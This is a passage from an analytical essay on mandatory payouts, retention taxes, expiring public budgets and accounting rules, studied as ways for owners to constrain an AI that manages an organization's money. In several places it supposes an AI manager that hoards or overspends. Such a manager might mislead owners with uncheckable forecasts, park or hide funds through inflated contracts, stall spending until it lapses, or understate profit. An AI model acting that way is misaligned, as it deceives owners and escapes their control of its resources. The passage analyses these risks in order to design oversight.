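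Covenant-lite borrowers often still face a maintenance test on a separate credit line. Mitchell Berlin, Greg Nini and Edison Yu showed in *Concentration of Control Rights in Leveraged Loan Syndicates* (2020) that the banks providing these credit lines almost always kept traditional financial covenants. This may preserve much of the discipline while making renegotiation easier, since a struggling firm has to bargain with only a few banks.

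But many of these tests apply only when the firm has drawn a large part of its credit line, often 35 or 40 percent. A firm with plenty of free cash flow may never need to draw on it, so the tests might never apply to an AI manager with surplus cash it could waste.

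## Payouts required by law or by state owners

Loan terms cannot restrain a firm that does not need to borrow, but a law can still make it pay its owners. Most mandatory payouts are a share of profit, so unlike loan interest, they fall in a bad year.

The example based on Stulz's model shows why this matters. With good and bad years equally likely, a fixed payment of 60 left an expected loss of 10. If the firm instead has to pay out a share of its cash, which is 60 in a bad year and 140 in a good one, the results are as follows:

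| Share paid out | Paid in a bad year | Paid in a good year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 14.5 |
| 30% | 18 | 42 | 8.35 |
| 43% | 26 | 60 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 7.5 |

Even the 30 percent rule does better than the fixed payment, because it leaves the firm with more money in bad years. At 50 percent, the firm has to give up some of its good projects in good years too. The example treats profit and cash as the same thing, but actual laws start from reported profit, which a manager may be able to understate.

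### Minimum-dividend laws

Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Greece require many of their companies to pay a minimum dividend. The Chilean rule below comes from *Ley 18046* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2026), and the Greek one from the 2018 company law as the Hellenic Parliament passed it. *Infografia Distribucion de Utilidades*, published by Colombia's company regulator, Supersociedades, summarizes the Colombian rules, and a Brazilian government note on gov.br quotes the Brazilian statute.

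| Country | Minimum dividend | Profit it applies to | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The share set in the bylaws, or half if they set none | Net profit adjusted for the legal reserve and other items | Whoever writes the bylaws |
| Chile (listed companies) | 30% | Net profit after absorbing past losses | Holders of all issued shares, unanimously |
| Colombia | 50%, or 70% once reserves exceed subscribed capital | Net profit after absorbing past losses | Holders of 78% of the shares represented at the meeting |
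| Greece | 35% | Net profit minus the legal reserve and unrealized gains | A special majority, down to 10%; 80% of the capital represented, down to nothing |

The percentages are hard to compare because the laws apply them to different amounts. Suppose a Greek company reports a profit of 100, of which 20 is an increase in the value of property it hasn't sold. It subtracts the 20 and puts 5 into its legal reserve, so it must pay a dividend of 35 percent of 75, or 26.25. A Chilean company that earns 100 after losing 40 the year before owes 30 percent of 60, or 18.

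In Brazil, company bylaws often replace the default dividend of one-half with 25 percent of adjusted profit, according to BMA, a Brazilian law firm. Managers can also withhold the dividend by telling shareholders that the company's finances don't allow it. They must then hold the money in a special reserve and pay it when the finances improve, unless later losses use it up. Lawyers have debated whether this exception covers only a shortage of cash. An AI manager that prepared the company's cash forecasts could abuse the exception, so the owners would want someone else to decide whether the company could afford to pay.

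The other three laws let shareholders waive the minimum. Chile's is the strictest, since the holder of a single share can insist on the 30 percent. Colombia once required the votes of 70 percent of the shares for a waiver, but a 1995 law raised this to 78 percent, according to an official opinion published by Ámbito Jurídico. Supersociedades' *Oficio 220 027171 de 2019* (2019) explains that Colombian shareholders need this large majority only to pay less than the minimum. An ordinary majority can approve a larger dividend.

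These rules mainly protect small shareholders from a controlling shareholder who would rather keep the profit in the company. An AI-run organization with one owner would have no such conflict, so the owner could keep the right to waive the payout without hurting other shareholders. But the manager might talk the owner into a waiver every year with forecasts the owner couldn't check. A manager would find it much harder to persuade every shareholder of a widely held Chilean company, even when the company had a good use for the money.

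A payout limits the manager only if cash leaves the company. Greek and Colombian shareholders can vote by large majorities to take the dividend in new shares instead, which leaves the manager with as much money as before. Chile requires companies to pay the minimum dividend in cash. Chilean law also prevents the annual meeting from postponing its decision on the accounts and the dividend. If shareholders reject the balance sheet and then reject its replacement, the board loses office, and the directors who approved the replacement cannot be reelected for the next full term.

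Another provision of the Chilean statute deals directly with overinvestment. In some circumstances, shareholders can make the company buy back their shares if two rating agencies downgrade the shares because managers started major projects without regard to an adequate return. The company normally pays the average market price over the previous six months. Shareholders can therefore take money out of a firm that is wasting it, but only after independent analysts have identified the waste.

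Lawmakers have exempted companies from mandatory payouts when they expect those companies to need their profits. Colombia's simplified companies, a flexible legal form, are exempt unless their bylaws adopt the payout rules. According to a legal commentary in Correio Braziliense (2024), a Brazilian law meant to encourage startups exempts closed companies with gross revenue below 78 million reais a year. Some lawyers interpret the same wording as letting shareholders divide the profit however they like.

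Chile also limits payouts by insurers with little spare capital. Under a law published in the Diario Oficial (2020), an insurer with between 1.1 and 1.2 times the capital it needs for its risks may pay out at most half its profit, and one with less than 1.1 times may pay nothing. These limits override the 30 percent minimum payout. If Delaware added a required payout to its draft law for AI-managed companies, it could likewise specify the level of capital below which the capitalization duty comes before the payout.

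### Effects on payouts and investment

In *Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (2000), Rafael La Porta and three colleagues used data on about 4,000 companies in 33 countries to test two possible explanations for dividends. One is that shareholders with strong legal rights can force companies to pay them. The other is that companies in countries with weak shareholder rights pay dividends to earn a good reputation before they sell more shares.

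Companies paid higher dividends where the law protected shareholders better, which supports the idea that shareholders extract dividends. In those countries, fast-growing companies paid less than slow-growing ones, so shareholders there seem to have let companies keep cash they could use well. A fixed minimum payout applies regardless of growth, although shareholders who can waive it may do so for a growing company.

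The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a minimum-dividend law. La Porta and the same colleagues found in *Law and Finance* (1998) that only countries with French-influenced civil law had such rules, and these countries tended to protect shareholders poorly in other ways. Low payouts in such a country could mean that the law had failed to raise them, or that they would have been even lower without it.

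*Mandatory Dividend Rules* (Martins and Novaes, 2012) found little evidence that the Brazilian rule made it harder for companies to invest, but it also described loopholes that allow companies to pay less. These loopholes may be part of the reason the rule had so little apparent effect on investment. A stricter rule would be more likely to take cash from wasteful managers, but also to stop good projects.

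Brazilian officials, by contrast, asked for comments in 2022 on loosening the mandatory dividend requirement, as Ministério da Economia's *Relatório Tomada de Subsídios Seae 02/22 sobre Flexibilização do Dividendo Obrigatório* (2022) records. Greek companies still use the minimum-dividend articles. Euro2day's *DEI* reports that shareholders of the power company DEI approved a dividend of €0.60 a share for 2025 under those articles.

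### Taxes on retained profit

A government can also tax the profits that companies keep. The US Congress did this in 1936 with a surtax on undistributed profits. The rate was 7 percent on retained profits up to a tenth of a company's income, and rose in steps to 27 percent on retained profits above six-tenths. A company with income of 100 owed 5.3 if it kept 40 and 20.5 if it kept everything.

In *Free Cash Flow, Shareholder Value, and the Undistributed Profits Tax of 1936 and 1937* (1994), William Christie and Vikram Nanda found that share prices rose on average when Franklin Roosevelt's administration announced the surtax, even though it would cost companies money. The gains were larger for companies that had been paying out little, which suggests that shareholders thought managers had been retaining too much profit. Companies increased their dividends after the announcement.

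That is some of the most direct evidence that shareholders value a limit on retention, but it measures what investors expected, not what companies would have done with the money. Roosevelt had proposed repealing other corporate taxes at the same time, which may have contributed to the rise.

In *Internal Finance and Investment* (1995), Charles Calomiris and Glenn Hubbard studied the companies that paid the surtax. A company that paid a 27 percent tax on its last dollar of retained profit must have had a strong reason to retain it. The companies that paid the highest rates tended to be small and growing, and their investment followed their cash flow closely. Calomiris and Hubbard concluded that these companies found outside money expensive, as in Myers and Majluf's model. Most other companies could pay larger dividends without cutting investment.

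The two studies are compatible, because retention could be wasteful at the average company and valuable at a minority of growing ones. A tax is better for that minority than a strict payout requirement. But a company's willingness to pay the tax doesn't prove that its projects are good, because the manager pays with the company's money. An expansionist manager with a surplus of 60 could pay it all out and have nothing left to spend, or pay 27 percent in tax and spend the remaining 43.8. An AI manager that maximized growth would pay the tax unless the owners stopped it.

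Congress cut the surtax sharply in 1938 and soon let it lapse. The United States still imposes a 20 percent tax on earnings that a corporation accumulates beyond the reasonable needs of its business so that its shareholders can avoid tax. To apply this tax, officials have to argue about what the business needs, which is close to asking whether its good projects cost 80 or 140.

South Korea introduced a tax on retained corporate income in 2015, aimed at large companies and members of big business groups. A company could choose a target of spending either 80 percent of its income on investment, wage increases and dividends combined, or 30 percent on wage increases and dividends alone. It paid a 10 percent tax on any shortfall.

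For a company with income of 140, the broader target would be 112. If it spent 80 on good projects and kept the other 60 in the bank, it would fall short by 32 and owe 3.2. If it put the 60 into a bad project instead, it would owe nothing. The tax therefore discouraged hoarding cash but not overinvesting. Of the two AI managers described earlier, only the one that maximized the bank balance would owe the tax.

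Korea also gave some shareholders tax relief on dividends in the same period, so the retention tax may not be the only cause of a rise in payouts after 2015. In 2018 the government replaced the retention tax with a version that no longer counted dividends toward the target. Officials wanted companies to spend more on wages and on smaller business partners, and critics had complained that companies could meet the old targets by rewarding shareholders.

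### Property trusts and foundations

American real estate investment trusts (REITs) are companies that own property or lend against it. They must distribute at least 90 percent of their taxable income each year, not counting capital gains. In return, they can deduct dividends from their taxable income and so pay little or no corporate tax. A REIT that fails to distribute enough can lose this treatment, so its shareholders have a strong reason to insist on the payout.

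The rule makes a REIT pay out less of its cash than the percentage suggests, because taxable income is calculated after deducting depreciation, which accounts for wear on buildings and uses no cash that year. If a REIT has 100 in cash left after operating costs and interest, and deducts 40 for depreciation, its taxable income is 60. It must pay out 90 percent of that, or 54, and can keep 46. The tax authority also lets publicly traded REITs pay part of the dividend in shares, as long as shareholders can choose cash for at least 20 percent of the total.

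REITs can still grow because the rule allows them to raise new money. A trust that pays out 54 can sell shares for 200 the same year and buy more buildings than it could have bought with the 54. Ott, Riddiough and Yi (2005), in *Finance, Investment and Investment Performance*, found that REITs funded most of their investment with new shares and long-term debt, and only a small part with retained earnings.

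This is close to the arrangement Easterbrook described, and how well it works depends on how closely new investors inspect the company. Many REITs now sell shares gradually on the stock exchange at the market price, without presenting each acquisition to investors first. A rising share price may let their managers expand with little inspection.

In *Debt, Agency, and Management Contracts in REITs* (2000), Dennis Capozza and Paul Seguin found wasteful expansion among trusts managed by outside firms, whose fees often depend on the value of the assets they manage. These trusts earned about as much from their properties as trusts with their own managers, but their shareholders did markedly worse, largely because the trusts borrowed more and at higher interest rates. They concluded that the fees encouraged managers to expand with expensive debt. An AI manager told to maximize assets would have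 the same reason to borrow, even if the trust paid out 90 percent of its taxable income.

A private foundation in the United States generally has to spend about 5 percent of the value of its investment assets on charitable purposes each year. Grants and the reasonable administrative costs of making them count toward this. A foundation that spends too little owes a tax of 30 percent of the shortfall, followed by a tax of 100 percent if it still doesn't make up the shortfall.

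Foundations can grow under this rule without raising any money. One with 1,000 in assets must spend about 50, so if its investments earn 80, it ends the year with 1,030. A foundation can also meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity that the foundation's managers may still influence.

An annual charge on assets works against a manager that hoards because it reaches profit the manager has already kept, which a dividend rule never touches again. The AI manager that keeps 5 of its surplus every year has 50 after ten years. If it had to pay out 5 percent of its accumulated balance each year and the hoard earned nothing, it would have about 40, and the balance could never exceed 100. If the hoard earned much more than 5 percent, it could grow without limit, as a foundation's endowment can.

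### China's state-owned enterprises

A state that owns a company can tell it to pay a dividend, but for more than a decade China didn't require this of its state-owned enterprises. When it reformed its tax system in 1994, many of them were losing money and paying for their workers' housing, schools and hospitals, so the government let them keep their after-tax profits as a temporary measure.

The measure was still in place in the mid-2000s, although the reasons for it no longer applied. By then the surviving enterprises had closed many loss-making plants and handed over many of their social duties, and those in industries such as oil and telecommunications were very profitable. Louis Kuijs, William Mako and Chunlin Zhang argued in the World Bank note *SOE Dividends* (2005) that the state should collect dividends, partly because enterprises were investing their retained profits with too little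 outside scrutiny.

The government began collecting a share of profit under rules it issued in 2007. Enterprises owned by the central government in industries such as tobacco, oil, power, telecommunications and coal paid 10 percent, and most others paid 5 percent. Military manufacturers and former research institutes were temporarily exempt. The government raised the rates in 2011 and again in 2014. The 2014 rates were 25 percent for tobacco and 20, 15 or 10 percent for most other groups, and a few policy enterprises were exempt.

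In 2013 the Communist Party set a goal of 30 percent by 2020, which the 2014 schedule did not reach. In January 2024 the State Council issued new guidance on collecting and spending these profits, so the 2014 rates are best read as a baseline for later changes.

Even the higher rates leave most of the profit with the enterprise. The rates also apply to the parent company of each state group, whereas many of the profitable businesses are listed subsidiaries. When a subsidiary pays a large dividend, much of the money stays with the parent, whose managers can spend it on something else.

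The government put the dividends into a separate state capital budget and, in the early years, spent most of that budget on the enterprises themselves, through new capital, restructuring and support for particular industries. Only a small part went to the general budget, which pays for public services. Suppose an enterprise earns 100, pays 20 to the state and receives 15 back as new capital. Its official payout rate is 20 percent, but its managers lose control of only 5 percent of its earnings.

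REITs also receive new money after paying dividends, but from investors who can refuse. In China, the state both collected the dividends and provided the new money. An enterprise whose managers had influence with officials could expect some of its dividend back, much as the managers of rescued state firms came to expect help. Returning dividends to state enterprises isn't always wasteful, because officials can move capital from an enterprise with few good projects to one with many. To do so, they must judge the projects and be willing to disappoint the enterprise that paid.

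Studies of listed companies suggest that the retained money encouraged overinvestment. Wei Minghai and Liu Jianhua (2007), in the Chinese journal *Management World*, found that state-controlled companies with low cash dividends overinvested more, and that better governance reduced overinvestment. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2011), in *Government Intervention and Investment Efficiency*, found that state-controlled companies' investment responded less to investment opportunities than private companies' investment did.

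Neither result shows that a higher dividend would have solved the problem. Officials may want a state enterprise to build a plant for jobs or local growth, so a bad project may be partly the owner's choice. A mandatory payout helps an owner who wants value and cannot control the manager, but it does much less when the owner also wants expansion.

### Sweden's dividend targets

Sweden has an explicit dividend policy for its state-owned companies. The government, as owner, agrees financial targets with each company's board, and the shareholders' meeting adopts them. The targets usually cover profitability, the balance between debt and equity, and the share of profit to be paid out. For the power company Vattenfall, the payout target is 40 to 70 percent of profit after tax.

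A company with only a dividend rule can pay out half of its profit every year and still build up more capital than it needs. If it also has a capital target, the owner can see the excess and ask for an extra dividend. A company below its target can keep more of its profit until it meets the target again. Vattenfall paid no dividend for several years in the mid-2010s, when falling electricity prices had reduced the value of its power plants.

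The dividends go to the government's budget, and a company that wants new capital has to ask for it separately. This makes the return of money more visible than it was under China's early arrangements. Sweden's government can still change a target or accept a lower dividend, so the policy is not a hard claim. It also depends on officials who understand the company well enough to argue with its board. An owner of an AI-run organization could copy the combination of targets, but would have to get independent figures on how much capital the organization actually needs.

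### Commitments by AI developers

AI developers have considered promising part of their future profits to the public. The best-known proposal is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. A company that signed the clause would commit to donating a share of its profits if AI made those profits extraordinarily large relative to world economic output.

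In an illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent on those between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company would start to owe money once its yearly profit passed $100 billion. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, about a tenth of its profit.

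O'Keefe and colleagues argue that companies should sign the clause before anyone knows which of them will succeed, because each then sees only a small chance of ever having to pay. The company that succeeds will later have a great deal to lose by honoring the promise and may be powerful enough to resist enforcement. Payment also depends on profit, so a developer might avoid it for years by spending all its income on data centers, although accounting rules would make this harder by spreading the cost of the buildings over time. No leading developer is known to have signed the clause.

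OpenAI made a related commitment and later removed it. In 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a nonprofit, created a company that capped outside investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

The cap limited what investors could receive but did not require the company to pay anyone. The company could have reinvested its profits indefinitely without reaching the cap, leaving its managers in control of the money. Press reports in 2023 also described an agreement to raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

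OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would replace the capped structure with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. It completed the change on October 28, 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions and decided not to object. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

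Whether the nonprofit gained or lost from the change depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose the old caps would have allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total. Ignoring the right to extra shares, a 26 percent stake would be worth more to the nonprofit than the old arrangement if the company's total value stayed below about $1.35 trillion. Above that, in the extreme outcome for which the cap was designed, the old arrangement would have given the nonprofit more, and the gap would widen as the company's value rose.

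Investors had pressed for the change. Those who invested $6.6 billion in October 2024 could have converted their investment into debt if OpenAI failed to restructure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a $40 billion investment that could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Easterbrook argues that having to raise money from outsiders protects the people a company is run for. OpenAI's new investors instead used their bargaining power to remove a limit that would have sent money to someone else.

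## Expiring budgets in public agencies

Unlike Chinese state enterprises, which kept whatever profit the government didn't collect, a public agency with an annual budget loses whatever it doesn't commit before the year ends. Its budget comes from an appropriation, a law that lets the agency spend up to a stated amount for a stated purpose. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, calls the time an agency has to use this authority the period of availability. For most operating budgets, that is one fiscal year, ending September 30. Congress gives some programs several years and others no deadline.

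An agency uses its budget authority by making obligations, which are binding commitments such as signed contracts. If Congress appropriates 100 and the agency has obligated 80 by September 30, it can't make new commitments with the other 20. For five more years it can pay bills on existing commitments and cover some increases in their cost. The Treasury then cancels whatever remains.

Expiring budgets keep an agency from accumulating money, even without debt or dividends. The money stays in the Treasury until a bill falls due, so nobody has to sue the agency or get a manager to sign a payment to recover what is unspent. The AI manager of an A-corp could block a dividend by refusing to authorize it, but an AI manager in an agency could not block a lapse unless it also controlled the Treasury's accounts.

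It could, however, spend the money before the deadline. GAO reviewed funds that several agencies had received under a 2023 appropriations act and found that the agencies had obligated over 98 percent of the money by September 30, 2025. This doesn't prove waste, but it means very little money was left to expire.

### Reserves and the September surge

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, explain how a deadline can cause waste even in a well-meaning agency. Their agency doesn't know what it will need later in the year, and each extra dollar it spends in one period is worth less than the one before. In a version with two periods and a budget B, it chooses its early spending x₁ so that

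α₁v′(x₁) = E[α₂v′(B − x₁)]

Here v′ is the value of one more dollar of spending, α₁ and α₂ measure how pressing needs are in each period, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The agency saves until a dollar saved is worth as much, on average, as a dollar spent now. In the last period it spends everything left, even if the purchases are worth little.

Suppose an agency has set aside $20 in case its roof fails. The roof has a one in four chance of failing, and each dollar would then be worth 3. Otherwise the agency will spend the money on furniture worth 0.6 per dollar. Each dollar in the reserve is worth 1.2 on average, so the agency is right to keep it rather than spend it early on something worth 1, even though it ends up buying furniture in three years out of four.

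The law encourages such reserves because it forbids agencies to commit more money than they have. GAO reports that the Board of Veterans' Appeals exceeded its budget by $372,876 after paying legal settlements. The board now sets aside $1 million at the end of every fiscal year for similar payments.

In Liebman and Mahoney's model, the waste depends on the assumption that the agency gets no benefit from money it returns. An AI agent told that unspent money would count for nothing would have the same reason to buy the furniture, but one that valued each returned dollar at a full dollar would let the 20 lapse.

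The researchers tested the model on federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth about $2.6 trillion. Agencies spent 8.7 percent of the year's total in the last week, compared with 1.9 percent if spending had been even. That was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Spending on construction, office furnishings and information technology rose especially sharply.

Liebman and Mahoney also looked at quality, because a surge could be harmless if agencies were only leaving good purchases until last. They used a government database of ratings for 686 major information-technology projects, worth about $130 billion. The ratings covered cost, schedule and the judgment of each agency's chief information officer. For projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year, the odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high, depending on the comparison. If, for example, one in five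 ordinary projects were rated poorly, those odds would imply poor ratings for 35 to 58 percent of the late ones.

That is strong evidence that technology projects bought late in the budget year went worse, but weaker evidence about whether agencies needed them, since an agency may need a project that runs late or have no use for one that finishes on time.

The Department of Justice is a useful comparison because Congress lets it move some unused money into a fund for technology and other equipment. Its technology spending rose only slightly at year-end, which suggests that carry-over changes the timing of spending. In an early version of the study, the one major project that the department began in the last week of the year had a rating well above average, but one project can't establish that carry-over improves quality.

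### The surge in 2025 and 2026

The surge has continued since the period that study covers. Open the Books' *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities not Lavish Dinners* reports that the Pentagon spent $93.4 billion on grants and contracts in September 2025, the most for any federal agency in one month since at least 2008. It spent $50.1 billion of this in the last five working days, according to the group. The Fiscal Times' *The Pentagon’s $93 Billion ‘Use It or Lose It’ September* (2026) describes Open the Books as a conservative watchdog.

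Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts the Pentagon's unclassified contract spending for the whole year at $521 billion. The last five working days account for nearly 10 percent of that, compared with about 2 percent if spending were even throughout the year. The comparison is rough because the September figures include grants, which the annual figure excludes.

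Other agencies also spent heavily late in the year. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025), their contracts came to $277.2 billion that year, with $103.6 billion, or 37 percent, in the last quarter. Part of the imbalance came from unusually low spending in the third quarter, when officials were cancelling contracts.

Late budgets also contribute to heavy spending in September. Congress didn't settle full-year funding for fiscal 2025 until March, almost halfway through the year, and agencies generally wait for an approved budget before making large purchases, according to Nextgov's *Government pacing toward increased IT contract spending despite DOGE cuts* (2025). Another law added billions in July. An agency with six months to spend a year's money will spend a lot of it in September even if all its projects are good.

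Open the Books lists lobster and high-end furniture among the purchases, but these examples don't show how much of the $93.4 billion was wasteful. *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (2018) similarly notes that in earlier years the press documented wasteful purchases every autumn, but researchers had done little systematic work. Nobody appears to have repeated Liebman and Mahoney's quality test on the 2025 spending. The timing pattern shows no sign of ending, since The National Law Review's *The Federal Fiscal Year-End Is Approaching* (2026) again warned contractors to expect a rush of awards and contract changes before September 30.

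### What carry-over saves and what it leaves behind

Carry-over lets an agency keep unused money for the next year. Its effect depends on how needs change from year to year. In a two-year example, an agency receives 100 each year, and its good projects cost either 80 or 120, with equal probability. As in the example based on Stulz's model, each unit missing from a good project loses 0.25, and each unit of low-value spending loses 0.4. The agency funds good projects first, then spends any remainder on low-value items if the money expires, or saves it if carry-over is allowed.

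| Cost of good projects, year 1 then year 2 | Loss if money expires | Loss with carry-over | Reserve after two years with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 80 | 16 | 0 | 40 |
| 80, 120 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 120, 80 | 13 | 5 | 20 |
| 120, 120 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 13 | 3.75 | 15 |

Carry-over reduces the average loss by 9.25, from 13 to 3.75. Avoiding waste accounts for 8 of that reduction, and funding good projects in an expensive second year accounts for the other 1.25. But the agency also holds an average reserve of 15 that it wouldn't have had otherwise. If it later wasted the whole reserve, it would lose another 6, for a total of 9.75, which is still less than the 13 it loses without carry-over.

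Carry-over produces these savings only if the agency wants to save for good projects. An expansionist manager would spend each year's money under either rule and lose the same 13. A manager that maximized its balance would be worse under carry-over, since it could withhold money from good projects to build up the reserve, which is pointless when unspent money expires.

Capping the agency's carryover at 20 would reduce the average reserve to 10 but raise the average loss to 5.75. Without a cap, the reserve would tend to grow over many years, because low-cost years can keep adding to it but high-cost years can't reduce it below zero. This happened in Britain under the End Year Flexibility scheme, which let departments build up large claims to unspent money. In 2010 the government cancelled those claims and announced a replacement scheme that limited how much departments could carry forward.

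The British case also illustrates a danger that Liebman and Mahoney foresaw. According to a Chicago Booth account of their work, agencies would ignore the option to carry money over and keep spending in September unless Congress promised not to take the savings for other purposes or cut later budgets in response. Liebman and Mahoney accept that carry-over would weaken Congress's control and might encourage officials to put off decisions, but they think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

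### Niskanen's budget-maximizing bureau

An agency also has a reason to spend its whole budget if any surplus would show that the legislature had given it too much. William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) explains how a legislature might come to do so. Agency officials want the largest possible budget and know what their services cost, while the legislature knows only what each level of service is worth to it. In this model, as Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* describes it, the bureau finds the largest output that costs just less than it is worth, then exaggerates the cost of any smaller amount.

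In an invented example, Q units of a service are worth 20Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 12 each. The best choice is 4 units, which are worth 64 and cost 48, for a gain of 16. The bureau instead offers 8 units for 96, exactly what they are worth. The last 4 units are worth 32 and cost 48, so they cancel the gain. An expiry date on the budget doesn't help, because the bureau needs the full 96 to produce 8 units.

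In the *American Political Science Review* in 1983, Miller and Moe observed that critics of Niskanen's model had most often attacked its assumption that officials maximize their budgets and suggested that officials may prefer slack, meaning resources beyond what the work requires. Niskanen partly agreed. According to The Monkey Cage's *The synergy of practice and theory* (2013), it troubled him that the bureau in his model usually produced too much but did so at the lowest possible cost. In 1975, drawing on a critique by Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger, he assumed that officials care about the "discretionary budget," the difference between what they receive and the minimum cost of their output.

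In the same example, a bureau that wanted slack might provide only 4 units but claim that they cost 64, leaving it 16 to spend as it liked. Expiry would stop it from saving the 16 but would also push it to spend the money by September, because returning any would reveal that 4 units cost less than 64.

Other critics dispute that the legislature is weak. Miller and Moe argued that a legislature doesn't have to reveal how much it would pay, and Brown, in *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, lists later attempts to show that Congress does control its agencies. An AI manager would fit Niskanen's assumptions best if it prepared the only cost estimates and its instructions rewarded it for the size of its program.

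### Keeping money past the deadline

An agency can legally avoid losing expiring money, without wasting it, by committing it early to something it will need later. Federal law generally requires an agency to use a year's money for that year's needs, but it allows exceptions, including service contracts of up to 12 months that run into the next fiscal year. An agency with 20 left on September 30 can sign a year-long maintenance contract for 20, which frees 20 of its next budget. This has the same effect as carrying the 20 over, and it may do less harm than spending it on unneeded furniture.

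A second method is to send the money to another agency. In a 2007 legal decision, GAO examined orders that the Defense Department had placed with GovWorks, a purchasing service in the Interior Department. Some of the orders didn't specify what Defense wanted to buy, so they hadn't created valid obligations, and GovWorks used the expired money for contracts. Auditors call this "parking" or "banking" funds. To prevent it, the Economy Act, a general law on purchases between agencies, requires the ordering agency to release any money that the other agency hasn't committed by the original deadline, but GovWorks operated under a different law.

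It is still hard to know how common parking is. At a House hearing in September 2026, witnesses from GAO and the Congressional Research Service testified that there was no comprehensive data on agreements between agencies, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Much of the discussion was about an arrangement between the Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health. Republicans called it lawful and potentially efficient, while Democrats argued that such transfers can get around Congress's decisions about where money should go. This dispute was about what the money was for rather than when it expired, but the missing data would make both kinds of problem harder to detect.

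Agencies can also keep a hidden reserve in old commitments. Before 1990, money that agencies had obligated but not paid out eventually went into merged accounts with no closing date. Agencies could use these accounts to pay for changes to old contracts without asking Congress for more money. Congress abolished the accounts in 1990 and introduced the five-year limit. An AI manager could recreate such a reserve by signing inflated contracts in September and reducing them later, if its suppliers agreed to apply the difference to new work.

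The executive can also use the deadline to avoid spending money the legislature approved. Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* explains that when a US president asks Congress to cancel funds, the president may withhold them for 45 days of continuous session while Congress decides. If the request arrives just before September 30, the money expires before Congress has to answer. President Trump used this "pocket rescission" on $4.9 billion in 2025 and proposed it for another $810 million in September 2026. Steptoe reports that GAO considers the practice unlawful without congressional approval and that the administration disagrees. The Supreme Court let the 2025 cancellation proceed without deciding whether it was legal. An AI manager could likewise block a program it was supposed to fund by delaying until the money lapsed, so a legislature would need to watch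 for spending that was too slow as well as too fast.

### If purchasing took seconds

Some year-end waste occurs because human purchasing is slow. An agency that needs two months to award a contract has to commit its reserve by the end of July, before it knows what it will need in August and September. Contracting staff who receive too many requests in September have less time to check each one. An AI manager that could compare suppliers and place an order in seconds could keep the reserve until the last day, then fund the best items from a list it had prepared months earlier. Haste would probably do less damage to late projects, though spending might become even more concentrated at the deadline.

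Spending faster would not make the lowest-priority items more valuable. When good projects cost 80 and the budget is 100, spending the last 20 still loses 8, whether it takes a month or a second. The agency would also still fear a smaller budget next year. Suppliers would still know the deadline and might raise their prices in anticipation. *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year* (Klymak and Baumann, 2022) investigated this possibility using detailed procurement records from Ukraine.

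Slow purchasing can limit the waste. If a contracting office can process only 12 of the remaining 20 before the deadline, the other 8 lapses and the waste falls from 8 to 4.8. An AI manager could spend all 20, or move it to another agency's account, before an auditor reviewed any of it. A legislature that relied on expiry would therefore have to restore some of the delay, for example by requiring a person outside the agency to approve large commitments in the last month.

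## Accounting choices that shrink the reported surplus

A company that must pay out a share of its profit usually calculates the profit itself. If its managers report a profit of 60 instead of 100, a company required to pay a 30 percent dividend pays 18 instead of 30, and the managers keep control of the other 12. A public agency can't shrink its unspent budget by changing its accounts, because the Treasury keeps the record.

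Enterprises gain more from understating their profits when payout rates are higher. *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's central state enterprises handed over 375 billion yuan in 2025, almost 79 percent more than the year before. The top rate, for tobacco, is now 35 percent, compared with 25 percent under the 2014 rates, so a tobacco enterprise that hid 100 yuan of profit would now avoid handing over 35 yuan instead of 25.

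### How the law measures the surplus

Company law protects creditors by capping dividends at the distributable surplus. In Britain this is roughly the company's total realized profit, minus its realized losses and the profit it has already distributed. A company that has earned 250, lost 90 and paid dividends of 100 can distribute 60. A rise in the value of its building doesn't count until it sells the building.

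Delaware law instead starts from the balance sheet. It defines surplus as the company's assets minus its debts and stated capital, and directors may use current values rather than those in the accounts. A company with no surplus can generally still pay a dividend out of profit from the current or previous year.

The legal surplus limits how much a company can pay in dividends, and a mandatory payout sets the least it must pay. Managers can often lower both amounts with the same accounting entry. If the British company deducts 60 for a lawsuit it expects to lose, its surplus falls to zero, and even an owner with all the votes cannot lawfully take a dividend. An AI manager that wanted to keep the cash would then have a legal reason to refuse to pay one.

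State owners also rely on reported figures. A Shanghai municipal government rule (2024) requires wholly state-owned enterprises to hand over part of their annual net profit. The city collects dividends on its shares in companies it only partly owns, so that income depends on both the companies' accounts and their decisions to pay.

### Five ways to report less profit

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years a firm expects to use it. If a machine costs 210 and should last seven years, the firm deducts 30 a year. If the managers say it will last only three, the firm deducts 70 a year and its profit falls by 40, although no more cash has left the firm.

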